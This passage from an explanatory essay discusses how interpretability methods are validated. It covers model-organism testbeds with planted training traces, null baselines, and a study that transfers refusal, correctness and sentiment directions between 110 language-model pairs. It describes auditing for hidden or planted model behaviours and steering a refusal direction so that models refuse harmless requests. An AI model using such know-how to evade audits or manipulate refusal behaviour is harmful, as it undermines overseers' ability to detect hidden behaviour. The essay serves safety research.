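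Method A's 8-point advantage over the baseline is also uncertain. Method A is right on 144 models and the baseline on 128. If both are right on the same 118 models, only A on another 26, and only the baseline on another 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for A's advantage runs from about 2 to 14 points. Method B is right on only four more models than the baseline, which could easily be chance.

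Method B does more than detect the trace. Two methods can be right about the same models for different reasons, and the laboratory can't tell those reasons apart using only the first set. On the second set, method A falls almost to the level of the baseline, while B stays 26 points above it. A laboratory with only the first set would probably have chosen A.

The baselines must have the same questions and answers as the methods, or a method may win only because it had more information from the model's ordinary output. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and designed Pando to control for it. The baselines also need the same access to an earlier version of the model, since the trace is a difference between two versions. The seven-recipe study of 61 models shows that building the second set is practical, at least for small models. Neither set shows which recipe is more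 like a real model's training, so B's advantage on the second set might not carry over to real models either.

### Where the comparison with other sciences breaks down

Unlike researchers who study patients or cells, interpretability researchers can read and change any activation, repeat an experiment exactly, and even rebuild the model under study to remove an alternative explanation, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench.

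Testbeds and nulls also take little computing time. An InterpBench network usually took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor, and a SynthSAEBench autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes. Randomising a network's weights is even quicker, so there is little excuse for publishing a new method without either kind of test. However, outsiders can't do any of this with a leading commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private.

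Interpretability's main disadvantage is that, unlike in CASP, no later experiment reveals the true answer. Switching off part of a network tests only one prediction of an explanation and doesn't reveal the full list of features or the algorithm the network uses. Chanin accepts that even the measures that passed all his checks could be wrong on language models, because nobody knows the models' true features.

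More than one interpretation may also fit the same data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model trained on data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might represent "doctor" or "male", and those data can't show which. Sentences about female doctors or male patients could settle the question. But new inputs can't distinguish two components that always do the same thing.

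For sparse autoencoders, it isn't clear that a complete list of true features exists. Hindupur and colleagues argue that the choice of autoencoder determines which concepts it can find. If they are right, a synthetic benchmark with known directions tests whether an autoencoder recovers a single correct set of features, which a language model may not have.

This matters less when researchers make a narrower claim. If they say that a certain direction makes a model refuse requests, they can test the claim without knowing the whole algorithm, by adding the direction to the activations and counting the refusals.

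### Tools carried between 110 pairs of models

Narrow claims of this kind have recently transferred between real models better than one might expect from the failures in other sciences. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (November 2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues applied tools built on one language model to another. They used 11 open models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

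They tested three tools. The first was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The second was a direction that picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and the third was a probe for whether a film review is positive or negative.

To carry a tool across, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then passed the tool through the map and measured how much of the effect of the second model's own tool it achieved:

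recovery = (effect of carried tool − no tool) / (effect of own tool − no tool).

For example, suppose a model refuses 2 percent of harmless requests normally, 82 percent with its own direction and 42 percent with the carried one. The carried direction adds 40 percentage points and the model's own adds 80, so recovery is 40/80, or 50 percent. The table gives average recovery, except in the last column, which gives the probe's accuracy. The models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent accuracy. ARC and TruthfulQA are two sets of multiple-choice questions.

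| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the tool's task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
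| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

With suitable prompts, tools carried from one model to another worked almost as well as the second model's own. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough. Model size mattered little, and a direction from a model with 1 billion parameters worked on one with 70 billion. The random directions are an important control because Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a direction carried between models changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

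Their explanation is that the map works only where it has data. They define a coverage score c, between 0 and 1, that measures how much of a tool lies in directions along which the map's training activations vary. If the two models are related linearly in that region, the angle θ between the carried tool and the native one (on average over noise) satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, a coverage of 0.95 keeps the angle below about 18 degrees, while a coverage of 0.8 allows about 37. In the refusal experiments, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99 percent, and those below 0.8 only 4 percent.

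Coverage can be low even when the data seem relevant. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16 percent. The correctness tool's input is a question followed by a possible answer, whereas the map's data contained only the questions.

This is good evidence that an interpretability result from one model can be informative about others. The study is also well controlled, with three kinds of control direction and five repetitions of the main experiments. But most chat models learn to handle refusal, correct answers and sentiment, whereas an unusual hidden behaviour in one model may have no counterpart in another.

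The method also requires knowing which prompts to use. They are easy to choose for refusal, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour may not know which prompts would bring it out. Carrying the refusal direction over doesn't save any labelling either, since the same 16 prompts of each kind are enough to build a native direction that recovers 97 percent of the effect. Carrying over the correctness and sentiment tools is more useful in this respect, because tools built from the second model's unlabelled activations alone were worse.

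Armstrong and colleagues tested only linear tools, and they say that sparse autoencoder features and circuits may need a different kind of map. None of their models had a planted behaviour. Researchers could apply the approach to testbeds by building a detector on a model organism and transferring it to a model that acquired a similar behaviour in another way. They would need at least one such model in which they had independently confirmed the behaviour.
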